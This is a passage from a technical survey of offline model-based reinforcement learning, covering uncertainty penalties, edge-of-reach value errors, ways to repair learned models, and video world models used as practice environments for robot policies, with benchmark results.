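Without the penalty, the robot picks the untried action. Any λ above 1.2 reverses that choice. With the choice reversed, the robot scores 2 points more if the untried action is really worth 3, and 3 points fewer if it is really worth 8.

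The robot has the same data, predictions and uncertainty in both cases, so no value of λ can make it choose correctly in both. The guarantee holds in both cases, but it is only that the robot will earn at least 3, which is less than the 5 it would earn from the familiar action.

### What the penalty gained on benchmarks

Most tests of offline methods use D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for simulated tasks. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Yu and colleagues used twelve of its datasets, covering three walking or running robots. SAC, which uses no model, averaged 4. MBPO, which uses a model without a penalty, averaged 24, and MOPO, which adds the penalty, averaged 37. The penalty helped on eleven of the twelve datasets. On the remaining one, which mixed expert and weaker runs of Hopper, it cut the score from 56 to 24.

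A pessimistic method can still learn behavior that isn't in the data. In another test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 on this task, while MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO scored only 14. This is the clearest evidence that the penalty can prevent failure when a policy has to go beyond the data, although it doesn't show why MBPO failed.

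### Ending the run at the edge of the known

MOReL draws a hard line instead. A detector labels each combination of state and action as known or unknown, and any unknown one sends the imagined agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave:

$$\hat{P}_p(\cdot \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \text{HALT with certainty} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown} \\ \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

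Each step in HALT gives a reward of −κ. In practice, the detector compares the predictions of four networks and labels a combination unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold.

In the maze with γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, suppose the networks disagree about pushing right against the upper wall cell. The route through the wall then leads to HALT on the second move and is worth −8.1, so the agent takes the bottom route, worth 0.53. But if the networks also disagreed about one move on the bottom route, standing still, worth 0, would be better than both routes. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps if the reward beyond them is large enough.

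Kidambi and colleagues prove a guarantee for a detector that never labels a combination known unless the model's error there is at most α. Let R be the largest reward in absolute value, and set κ = R. If the distribution of starting states is exact and the planner finds the best policy in the pessimistic model, that policy's real return falls short of the best possible return by at most:

$$4\gamma R h^2 \alpha + 2Rh\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

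The first term is the familiar loss from small errors over a long horizon. In the second, T is the number of steps before the best policy first takes an unknown action, and 2Rh is the range from the worst possible return to the best. With γ = 0.99, if the best policy first takes an unknown action at step 10, the second term alone is 90% of that range, and the guarantee is almost uninformative. If that happens at step 500 instead, the second term is only 0.7% of the range.

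Better algorithms can't do much to make up for missing data. Kidambi and colleagues construct environments in which every offline method must lose nearly as much performance as the bound allows. If the dataset has no record of what the best policy would do, no offline method can recover all of that policy's advantage.

The MOReL experiments also tested for exploitation directly. During training, the return in the pessimistic model closely tracked the real return and never substantially exceeded it, so there was no exploitation in the sense of inflated returns. On the twelve D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64, compared with 55 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the best model-free method tested.

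It is less clear that HALT accounts for MOReL's benchmark scores. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the MOReL paper with its released code and reports that the HALT state does not appear in the code. The penalty also seems to differ significantly between the two. The theorem and the benchmark scores may therefore apply to somewhat different algorithms.

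### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Both methods need to know where the model is wrong, and neural networks are poor judges of that. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, avoid the question by changing how the value function learns. Alongside the usual updates, training minimises this term:

$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

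It lowers the values of states and actions in imagined rollouts and raises the values of recorded ones. Where the two overlap, the changes largely cancel. Behaviour that occurs only in imagined rollouts gets the full reduction, whether or not the model is right about it.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, make the model itself pessimistic. Training alternates between improving the policy and altering the model to make that policy do worse. The model minimises:

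$$\lambda V^{\pi}_{\phi} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\left[\log \hat{T}_{\phi}(s', r \mid s, a)\right]$$

The first term is the policy's value in the model with parameters φ. The second rises when the model assigns low probability to what happened in the data. With a small λ, the second term dominates wherever there are recordings, so the model stays accurate there. Elsewhere the first term dominates, and training shifts the model's predictions towards outcomes that lower the policy's value. In the maze, no recorded move contradicts a solid wall, so once the policy starts going through the wall in the model, training tends to make the wall solid.

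The guarantee is similar to the others. A policy's return in the worst model that still fits the data is a lower bound on its real return, provided the real environment is among the models considered. Finding that worst model exactly is impractical, so RAMBO only approximates it.

Adversarial training raised RAMBO's average score over the twelve D4RL datasets from 58 to 69, though for some datasets the best setting was to leave it off. All the model-based methods in the comparison did badly on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Rigter and colleagues suggest that such methods may be too aggressive and run into walls.

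### Scores that depend on more than the method

Rigter and colleagues ran three configurations on each dataset and reported the one that did best in the real environment. They describe this limited online tuning as the field's most common practice, but it is impossible without access to that environment. When they instead chose the configuration by a rule based only on predicted values, RAMBO's average score fell from 69 to 65. COMBO's settings are also chosen without runs in the real environment.

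Implementation matters even more. In Rigter and colleagues' comparison, MOPO averaged 34, half of RAMBO's score. Two years later, *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) listed MOPO at 70 and RAMBO at 68 on the same twelve tasks. When a method's score can double between two tables, these scores are weak evidence about which form of pessimism works best.

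### A perfect model that made things worse

To test the effect of removing all model errors, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else in the training procedure. If exploitation of model errors were the main problem, performance should have improved.

The table shows scores for MOBILE, the strongest penalty-based method they tested, averaged over three datasets for each robot.

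| Robot | Learned model with penalty | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 85 | 76 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 |
| Walker2d | 98 | 8 |

Under the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero. MOPO's and MOReL's penalties would also be zero, so Sims and colleagues take these results to cover all methods that penalise uncertain dynamics. COMBO's penalty does not depend on uncertainty and would not vanish, so this experiment provides less evidence about COMBO.

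The short rollouts cause this problem. Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time along a corridor, the dataset covers cells 0 to 10, and each imagined rollout starts from a recorded cell and lasts three steps. The agent can reach cell 13 only on the last step of a rollout. Sims and colleagues call such a state *edge-of-reach*.

Imagined transitions can end in cell 13 but never start there, so its value affects other cells but no update corrects it. If the network happens to give it a value of 50 when its true value is 0, then with γ = 0.99 the value of cell 12 rises towards 49.5, cell 11 towards 49.0, and cell 10 towards 48.5. The policy learns to head right, even though the model predicts every move correctly.

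An error of 50 is already a problem, and in a neural network it can grow. Raising the value of cell 12 tends to raise the value of its neighbour, cell 13, which then raises the target for cell 12 again. On Walker2d, the estimated values exceeded ten billion.

An online agent that headed right would soon visit cell 13 in the real environment, and later rollouts could start there. With a fixed dataset, cell 13 stays at the edge. Edge-of-reach states can be real, whereas the hallucinated values that Aminmansour and colleagues studied come from states that an imperfect model invents.

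Sims and colleagues tested the explanation in a simple two-dimensional world where the agent knows the true dynamics. Rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved at first, then began to aim for places it had never tried, and finally headed for an arbitrary state at the edge regardless of reward. The researchers then found unusually direct evidence for the mechanism: the policy learned the task when they inserted the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states sampled.

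### Being pessimistic about values instead

The correct values are not available in practice, so Sims and colleagues propose a substitute called Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL). It drops the penalty on the dynamics and trains N value functions, usually ten, using the lowest of their estimates as the target:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s', a')$$

The value functions roughly agree where updates have corrected them, so taking the minimum changes little there. At cell 13, no update has corrected any of them, so they disagree and the minimum is likely to be low. An extra training term keeps the functions from becoming too similar.

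With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 88 on Half-cheetah, 103 on Hopper and 97 on Walker2d. With learned models, it averaged 85, 101 and 95, close to MOBILE's scores.

### How much of the failure was exploitation?

The exploding values came from a failure of value learning, not from inflated rewards. Rewards in the learned models stayed below 10 per step, so with γ = 0.99 no policy could be worth more than 1,000, far less than the learned value of ten billion. The models did not exaggerate the rewards either. On one Hopper dataset, the policy collected 2.37 per step in the model, compared with 2.44 under the true dynamics.

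RAVL's scores suggest that this failure causes most of the trouble on the D4RL walking and running tasks, at least for methods with short rollouts. Across the nine datasets, RAVL averaged 94 using learned models without penalizing their errors, while MOBILE, which does penalize them, averaged 97. But the comparison doesn't fully separate this failure from the exploitation of model errors. If a model error sends the agent to an unfamiliar state, RAVL's value functions will probably disagree there too, so taking their minimum also gives some protection against exploitation.

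Sims and colleagues argue that earlier penalties worked by accident, because the dynamics tend to be most uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie. MOPO's penalty did correlate with the disagreement between RAVL's value functions, but only moderately, with coefficients of 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets.

The result also doesn't show that exploitation is rare elsewhere. Sims and colleagues say that edge-of-reach effects dominate on these benchmarks because the learned models are so accurate. On tasks with camera images, they kept a penalty on the dynamics alongside RAVL because it improved performance. MOReL's experiments used a different type of training algorithm, a policy-gradient method, so the edge-of-reach test did not reproduce them. The falling returns that Kidambi and colleagues saw in them without safeguards may well have been caused by exploitation.

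None of this contradicts MOPO's theorem, because the theorem assumes that the agent finds the best policy in the penalised model. Short rollouts with a faulty value function don't find that policy, even when the model is perfect.

### Longer rollouts and no penalty

Recent papers still penalise uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to Proximal Policy Optimization for use on real robots, penalising epistemic uncertainty in particular. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout at any transition that is too uncertain, which is equivalent to MOReL with a reward of 0 in HALT. A reward of 0 is pessimistic only if the agent could otherwise expect a positive return. If every step has a reward of -1, ending the rollout early avoids further negative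 rewards, so training favours policies that reach uncertain transitions. MOReL avoids this by giving HALT a negative reward.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) remove the penalty. They train a policy with memory to maximise its average return across an ensemble of 100 models, using one model for each rollout. Because the policy can't identify the model in advance, it learns to test uncertain actions and adapt to the results.

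Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded one pays out half the time, and the dataset contains no plays of the other. A large enough penalty makes the agent play the recorded machine forever. Without a penalty, the agent, once deployed, briefly tries the other machine and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the unknown machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. The same approach would also solve the two-action problem if the robot could choose repeatedly, but it means making some mistakes after deployment. For safety-critical uses, they suggest bringing the penalty back.

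Removing the penalty makes overestimated values a bigger danger, and their answer is to make rollouts longer, which gives the value function less weight. Their method, NEUBAY, continues each rollout until the ensemble's disagreement passes a cut-off taken from the recorded data. Many rollouts last for hundreds of steps. Stricter cut-offs make the rollouts shorter, and on the twelve D4RL datasets they were disastrous:

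| Cut-off for disagreement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highest level in the data | 80 |
| 99.9th percentile | 70 |
| 99th percentile | 45 |
| 90th percentile | 23 |

Relying less on the model made the agent worse, and it usually overestimated values severely. This supports the edge-of-reach account. It also complicates the case for short rollouts, although long rollouts worked here only because the method stopped them when the models disagreed. The models also needed a normalisation layer to keep their predictions from diverging.

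Small penalties made almost no difference to NEUBAY's average, while the largest cut it from 80 to 57. The effect varied widely between tasks, and on one Hopper dataset a suitable penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Across the twelve datasets, NEUBAY came close to the best pessimistic method's average of 84, but Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset using the real environment.

On AntMaze, NEUBAY averaged 29, compared with 65 for the best model-based method. Adding a penalty made NEUBAY's results worse. Ni and colleagues attribute the poor results to narrow data, frequent contacts that are hard to model, and rewards too rare to guide the policy.

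## Can the model be repaired where the policy misuses it?

Pessimism leaves the model's errors in place and keeps the policy away from them. This hurts performance whenever the model's prediction about an untried action was correct. Repairing the model avoids this problem but requires new information, which can come from running the policy in the real environment or from someone who can recognise a false prediction.

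### Running the policy and refitting the model

The oldest repair is to run the policy in the real environment, add the results to the data, refit the model and train the policy again. ME-TRPO and MBPO both use this loop, and robotics researchers now run a similar one with video models.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for it. "Agnostic" means that the proof doesn't assume any available model is exactly right. They first analyse the method without the loop, which collects data once, fits a model and trains a policy. Let ν(s, a) be how often each state and action occurs in the data, and D_π(s, a) how often it occurs under policy π. The mismatch between the two is:

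$$c(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{D_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}$$

If a policy takes an action half the time and that action makes up 1% of the data, c is at least 50. If the action never appears in the data, as with the push against the wall, c is infinite.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the planner finds the best policy in the model, π̂. Then for any other policy π′:

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi') - \gamma h^2\,[c(\hat\pi) + c(\pi')]\,\epsilon$$

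Here h is the effective horizon and ε is the model's average error on the data, measured by total variation distance. The term c(π′) is unavoidable, because no method can compete with a policy whose behaviour the data barely covers. The term c(π̂) is the problem, because nobody knows π̂ before training, and optimisation tends to make c(π̂) large by steering π̂ towards places where data is scarce.

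In the loop, half of each round's new data comes from running the current policy and half comes from ν, which stays fixed. The model's average error on the policy's own behaviour is therefore at most twice its average error on that round's data, and c(π̂) drops out of the bound. If π̂ is now the best policy from all the rounds:

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi') - 2\gamma h^2\, c(\pi')\,(\epsilon_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

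ε_class is the lowest average error that any single model of the chosen type can achieve on the data from all rounds. ε_regret is the extra error from having to choose each model before seeing the next round's data, and with a suitable learning algorithm it shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

The guarantee therefore needs a type of model flexible enough to fit all the data, including data from bad early policies. It also needs exploration data that covers what a good policy does, such as an expert's demonstrations. The exploration half of the data can correct pessimistic errors. In the maze with a false wall in the bottom row and a prize in the corner, the agent's own runs never test that wall, but an expert's runs to the goal go through it.

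The theorem covers the best policy from all the rounds, or one chosen at random, but not each individual policy. It is therefore compatible with the Swimmer result, in which the policy got worse within each round. A few disastrous rounds barely change the average over a hundred, but they matter a great deal if each one destroys a robot.

Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, using linear models that could not represent the dynamics exactly. In tests of hovering and an aerobatic manoeuvre, the loop beat the one-off method with each of three sources of exploration data. In the hovering tests, the one-off method did well with only one of the three. An older version of the loop, which used expert data only in the first round, improved for a while and then levelled off.

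### Training the model on its own predictions

The states a model predicts late in a long rollout may never occur in reality, so real data contains no examples of what should follow them. *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (Talvitie, 2014) proposed *hallucinated replay*, which adds the model's own samples to its training data.

Suppose a ball rolls 1 cm per step. After five steps the real ball is at 5 cm, but the model predicts 5.3 cm. Ordinary training uses the example "from 5, go to 6". Hallucinated replay adds "from 5.3, go to 6", so the model learns to return to the real path instead of carrying the error forward.

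In several of Talvitie's experiments, planning worked with models trained this way and failed dramatically with models trained only on real experience. Talvitie's 2016 paper, *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyses when the method is likely to work and proves an error bound that ties planning performance to the model's ability to correct itself.

The ball case also shows a drawback, since the added training example is wrong for a real ball at 5.3 cm, which should roll to 6.3 cm. Randomness makes this worse. If the real ball bounces left by chance and the imagined one bounces right, both outcomes are correct, but the added example teaches the model that a ball on the right jumps to the left.

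*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) builds on an algorithm that combines hallucinated replay with data aggregation. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't require a perfect model, but it covers only deterministic environments. The paper also proposes training the reward function on states the model generates. A reward function trained only on real states could give an impossible state almost any score, which a policy could exploit.

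Self-correction addresses drift, but it doesn't fill gaps in the data. It would not help with the wall in the maze, because the false move starts from a real cell and the log doesn't record its true outcome.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Training usually rewards the model for accuracy and the policy for its imagined return, so a more accurate model can still produce a worse policy. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train both to maximise the same quantity. It is the discounted sum, over imagined rollouts, of this modified reward:

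$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r(s,a) + \log\frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{q(s' \mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

Here p is the real probability of a transition and q is the model's. The middle term penalizes transitions whose probability the model overestimates. A move through a solid wall has p = 0, so the penalty is infinite. For any model and any policy, the expected sum never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's real return.

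The real probabilities are unknown, so a classifier estimates the penalty by learning to tell real transitions from the model's. If it gives a transition a probability C of being real, the middle term is log(C/(1 − C)). If the classifier puts that probability at 1%, the penalty is 4.6.

The model learns to produce transitions that fool the classifier and lead to high returns. In a random environment, this makes the best model optimistic by design. Suppose a task has two equally likely outcomes, with returns of 1 and 3, so the real average is 2. Ignoring discounting, the best model gives the better outcome a probability of 75% and predicts an average of 2.5. The average log return in this model is 0.82, and the average penalty for departing from the real probabilities is 0.13. Subtracting the penalty leaves 0.69, the logarithm of the real average, so the penalty exactly cancels the optimism.

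Eysenbach and colleagues tested the penalty against exploitation in a grid-world experiment. They forced the model to make the same predictions throughout each three-by-three block of cells, so it wrongly predicted that the agent could sometimes move through obstacles. The agent solved the task with the penalty, but without it tried to go through a wall and failed. The penalty works much like a pessimistic one here, since the model was too coarse to be repaired.

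On larger robot tasks, however, the penalty discouraged exploration and hurt performance, so the practical version leaves it out of the policy's reward. Without it, the lower bound no longer applies. This version roughly matched MBPO on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks with complicated contacts. On a drawer-opening task, MBPO's value estimates became very large, which may be a sign of exploitation, while the new method's estimates were more accurate.

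Its model still made errors that favoured the policy. In a pushing task, the imagined puck moved towards the robot's arm before the arm touched it, much like the cylinder that moved by itself in Mishra and colleagues' plans. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that this bias may make exploration easier. That is plausible when new data keeps arriving, but with a fixed dataset and no penalty, the policy would be likely to exploit it.

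### A player that looks for the model's errors

Dann and colleagues make the model and the policy opponents in a two-player game. One player looks for the policy with the largest gap between real and simulated value, and the other changes the model to shrink that gap:

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_{\pi}\left|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\right|$$

In the maze, the first player would choose to press right every time, and the second would have to make the wall solid. Because the game uses an absolute value, it also penalises underestimates, which ordinary exploitation never exposes.

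Comparing every policy in both worlds is impractical. Dann and colleagues instead bound the largest gap by the solution to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem:

$$\max_\pi \left|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\right| \le \gamma L \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The average is over real runs. L is the maximum rate at which any policy's value changes between states in the model. The error e is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted next states would have to move to match the real ones. An agent rewarded with e therefore seeks out the places where the model is most wrong.

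In the maze, when an agent always presses right, the model is off by one cell on every move after the first, and these errors add up to 9 after discounting. Under this policy, the model values the wall cell at 1 and the cell beside it at 0.9, a difference of 0.1. The gap is 0.9 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.81, which matches the first table. The bound is usually looser, because L has to cover every policy and every pair of states.

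The algorithm repeatedly trains a critic to estimate e, sends an agent to collect real data where e is high, and retrains the model. The paper proves that the players' average strategies converge if both use algorithms whose regret vanishes, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

A second guarantee bounds the gap by the model's average error on its data, multiplied by a coverage constant. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee needs exploration data that covers one good policy, but this one needs data that covers every policy of interest. In return, the simulator can be used to train new policies without more real data.

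Dann and colleagues tested that use directly by building simulators from a million real steps each and training new policies entirely inside them, with no penalty for uncertainty. The four tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging it up, controlling a pendulum and reaching with an arm. Policies trained in the error-seeking method's simulators came close to the best possible real return on all four. Policies trained in the comparison simulators, which were conventionally trained on data from a reward-seeking agent, failed on three.

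This is strong evidence because the comparison uses real returns and gives both methods the same amount of data. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the critic-based training. The tasks are also small, and a model-free agent could probably learn them directly from a million real steps, so the benefit is a reusable simulator rather than a saving in data.

Another test used five simulated tasks whose initial data under-represented difficult regions, such as those with ground contacts and joint limits. The new method's error in those regions was lower than the baseline's by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. On the pendulum, its average error rose by almost 40% while its error in the difficult regions fell by more than half. The comparison gave the method an advantage, because it could sample any state it chose while the baseline received no new data.

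Seeking out errors is also risky outside a simulator. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that the agent often has to go where a stable expert never would.

### Asking people which prediction looks real

People can often recognise a false prediction without testing it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose showing someone two imagined rollouts, asking which is more physically realistic, and training the dynamics model directly on the answers. This requires no demonstrations or new runs.

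The method adapts a standard way of training reward models from human preferences. A rollout σ gets a score equal to its log-probability under the model, and the difference between two scores gives the predicted preference:

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rollout the person chose. Suppose the maze model gives a 90% chance that pressing right moves the agent into the wall and a 10% chance that the agent stays put. If a person sees both outcomes and chooses the second, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Training then shifts probability towards staying put, and once the two probabilities have swapped, the loss is about 0.1.

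The wording of the question matters because people asked which rollout does better at the task may prefer the three-step route through the wall to the seven-step route around it. Training on that answer would reinforce the exploit.

A preference carries much less information than a real transition, which gives the full next state. Training from scratch took about a million preference labels to reach errors comparable to those from 1,000 real transitions, though on one sliding-tile puzzle the labels did much better.

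Repairing an existing model is cheaper, since most of its predictions are already right. RENEW asks about states where an ensemble of three models disagrees. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained maze models on 500 transitions per ensemble member, then gave each method 1,600 labels. The table shows the share of transitions predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | Questions aimed at disagreement (RENEW) |
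|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Targeting the questions also preserved what the model had already learned. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 evenly spread labels made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

These results measure transition accuracy, not whether a policy trained in the repaired model does better in the real maze. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will, since the model of the small maze with the missing wall is also 97.2% accurate and the agent still walks into that wall.

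The labels also came from a program rather than from people. The program had access to the true next state and chose whichever prediction was closer to it, so the labels contained no mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this a diluted form of supervised learning. People would make mistakes, and they would probably miss subtle errors, such as a swimmer moving 5% too fast. The method targets obvious violations, such as objects passing through walls.

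Confident errors are also hard to repair this way. If all three models predict that the wall cell is open, RENEW rarely queries it. Even when it does, a model that assigns 99% probability to the false move produces two identical predictions about 98% of the time, and RENEW discards such ties.

On two simple control tasks with continuous states, evenly spread questions did better than RENEW in the standard setting. The tasks had only two and six state variables, so evenly spread questions already covered most of the space, and disagreement was a noisier guide to error. RENEW did better when the same number of labels had to be used in fewer, larger training updates.

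### Can data coverage predict the errors?

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that errors in video world models come mainly from gaps in data coverage. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, then looked for warning signs that need no labels or extra training.

One warning sign is how much a predicted frame changes when the system decodes it into an image and encodes it again. Another is how much the prediction shifts over the steps that turn random noise into a frame. A third is how much predictions vary with the starting noise. Hansen and Wang divide each measure by the amount of motion in the scene, because more motion raises all three.

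All three signals tracked the real quality of rollouts on held-out data, with rank correlations of about −0.8. The researchers also tested how well the signals identify tasks where the model fails. Each score below is the chance that a task with the failure ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Model ignores actions | Rollout no better than a frozen frame |
|---|---|---|
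| Three warning signs | 0.87–0.89 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Amount of motion | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Distance from training data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training frames | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The warning signs predict failures, but the table is mixed evidence about coverage. The two most direct measures of coverage, in the bottom rows, predict failures less well than the warning signs. The amount of motion predicts bad rollouts about as well as the warning signs do. Differences between noise samples can also reflect real randomness instead of missing data.

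Collecting more data gives a better test of the coverage explanation. Hansen and Wang gave the model 50 runs from each of ten new tasks, varying how they collected the runs, then used the model to plan in the real simulators. One collection method used the re-encoding signal as a reward, so the agent sought out situations the model was likely to get wrong. A random policy without a planner scored 0.118.

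| Extra training data | Planner's score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions that seek the warning sign | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Seeking the warning sign brought the planner to about 90% of the score it reached with expert or human data. But these averages come from only three episodes per task, and the combined condition also used more data.

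Extra training on data from random actions lowered the planner's score, even though it made the model's predictions much better. Imagined rollouts went from far less accurate than repeating the last frame to more accurate. The score may have dropped because the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates the training data, and random actions are a bad starting point. Expert data would improve that starting point as well as the model, so the scores don't isolate the benefit of repairing the model.

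Some errors, such as the faulty position labels in Wall, are not caused by poor coverage, and more data of the same kind would not have corrected them.

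## Does it still happen with today's large world models?

Policies still exploit learned simulators, even those built from video generators with billions of parameters. The clearest recent cases come from robotics, where researchers use these generators to train vision-language-action (VLA) policies. These are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The generated videos look realistic but can show a robot succeeding with actions that would fail in reality.

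### Turning a video generator into a practice environment

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy usually starts by imitating human demonstrations. It has to practise to do better than them, but practice on a real robot is slow and risks damage. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) describes a shift from using video models to check candidate actions towards using them as complete practice environments.

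An ordinary video generator only has to continue a clip plausibly. A simulator has to show what particular actions would do, so researchers add the robot's commands as an input and train the generator further on robot recordings. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, start from Wan2.2, a generator with about 5 billion parameters. A practice episode in their system, WoVR, works like this:

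1. Take a recorded camera image as the starting point.
2. The policy receives the latest image and the instruction, and outputs the next eight actions.
3. The video model generates the eight frames that should follow, given those actions, the first frame of the episode and the four latest frames.
4. A success detector, a small image classifier trained on labelled examples, checks the new frames. If it puts the probability of success at 50% or more, the episode earns a reward of 1.
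5. Otherwise the loop continues from step 2. An episode that reaches the time limit earns 0.

The policy learns from these rewards through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs the policy several times from the same starting image and compares the results. If run i earns reward Rᵢ, its *advantage* is:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training increases the probability of actions from runs with a positive advantage. If four runs in a group of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6. A false success therefore has the most influence on tasks the policy is bad at, where nearly every other attempt fails.

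*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system of this kind, discards any group in which all runs succeed or all fail, because those runs all have an advantage of zero and the policy can't learn from them. It then generates more runs until the batch is full. But if the policy can't yet do a task at all, every group kept for that task contains a false success.

### False successes in the video, the detector or both

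Such an environment has two learned parts, and a policy can exploit either. Suppose a robot has to lift a cup but closes its gripper just beside the cup.

| What the video shows | What the detector reports | Where the error is |
|---|---|---|
| The cup rises with the gripper | Success | Video model |
| The cup stays on the table | Success | Detector |
| The cup melts into the gripper | Success | Both |

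In the last row, the false video also gives the detector an image unlike any it was trained on.

Video models tend to predict success too often because their training data contains mostly successes. Zhu and colleagues note that the large robot dataset they use consists mainly of successful runs, so they also train their model on the policy's own attempts, including failures. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave their video model recorded actions and checked whether the predicted outcome, success or failure, matched the real one. Across three tests, the outcomes matched in 90% to 92% of cases when the training data included near misses, and in 54% to 66% when it didn't.

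Liu and colleagues build the detector into the video model, as an extra output computed from the same internal features. Its output matched the real outcome in 88% to 94% of cases on those tests, compared with 58% to 84% for a general-purpose vision-language model applied to the generated frames. However, because the detector and the video model share features, one internal error could produce both a false video and a false reward, which makes the detector a less independent check.

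Zhu and colleagues present their detector as a way to avoid reward hacking. They argue that short predictions make rewards hard to define, so they generate complete episodes and judge the outcome. This removes the need for a hand-designed measure of progress, but the detector can still be wrong. It counts an episode as a success if *any* short clip in it passes a threshold. If each clip had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 39% of failed episodes with 50 clips would count as successes. Overlapping clips tend to share mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but a policy could raise it by learning what triggers false alarms.

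### Starting near the decisive moment and refitting once

Jiang and colleagues give the example of a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but fails when the robot tries it. They call such mismatches hallucinations and warn that reinforcement learning will favour them. WoVR makes the video model more stable and also uses two safeguards.

Some imagined episodes start from real frames recorded shortly before the point where the original policy usually fails. As with MBPO's short rollouts, this gives the model fewer steps in which to drift before the episode reaches that point.

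WoVR also refits the video model once. It first trains the model on 1,500 real episodes from the original policy. After practice inside the model, the improved policy collects 1,000 more real episodes, and WoVR updates the model with them before practice resumes.

They tested the system on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks, in place of a real environment. The original policy had imitated one demonstration per task. The tasks were divided into four groups of ten, and each of the other methods could use 2,500 LIBERO episodes per group.

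| Training | Average success | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| GRPO in the real environment | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

The learned simulator's advantage in the second row comes from supplying more episodes, not from being better than the real environment. GRPO needs many episodes, and 2,500 were too few. A video model trained on those 2,500 can generate as many more as the policy needs.

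A further test on two of the four task groups separates the safeguards:

| Version of WoVR | Average success |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.0% |
| No refit, 1,500 episodes from the original policy | 75.8% |
| No refit, 2,500 episodes from the original policy | 77.5% |
| Refit, but every imagined episode starts at the beginning | 79.7% |
| Complete system | 82.5% |

Replacing 1,000 of the original policy's episodes with episodes from the improved policy added 5 points, and starting near decisive moments added about 3. Differences this small may partly be luck. But most of the improvement came without refitting the model, so any exploitation of the first model's errors did not stop the policy from learning a lot that also worked outside the model.

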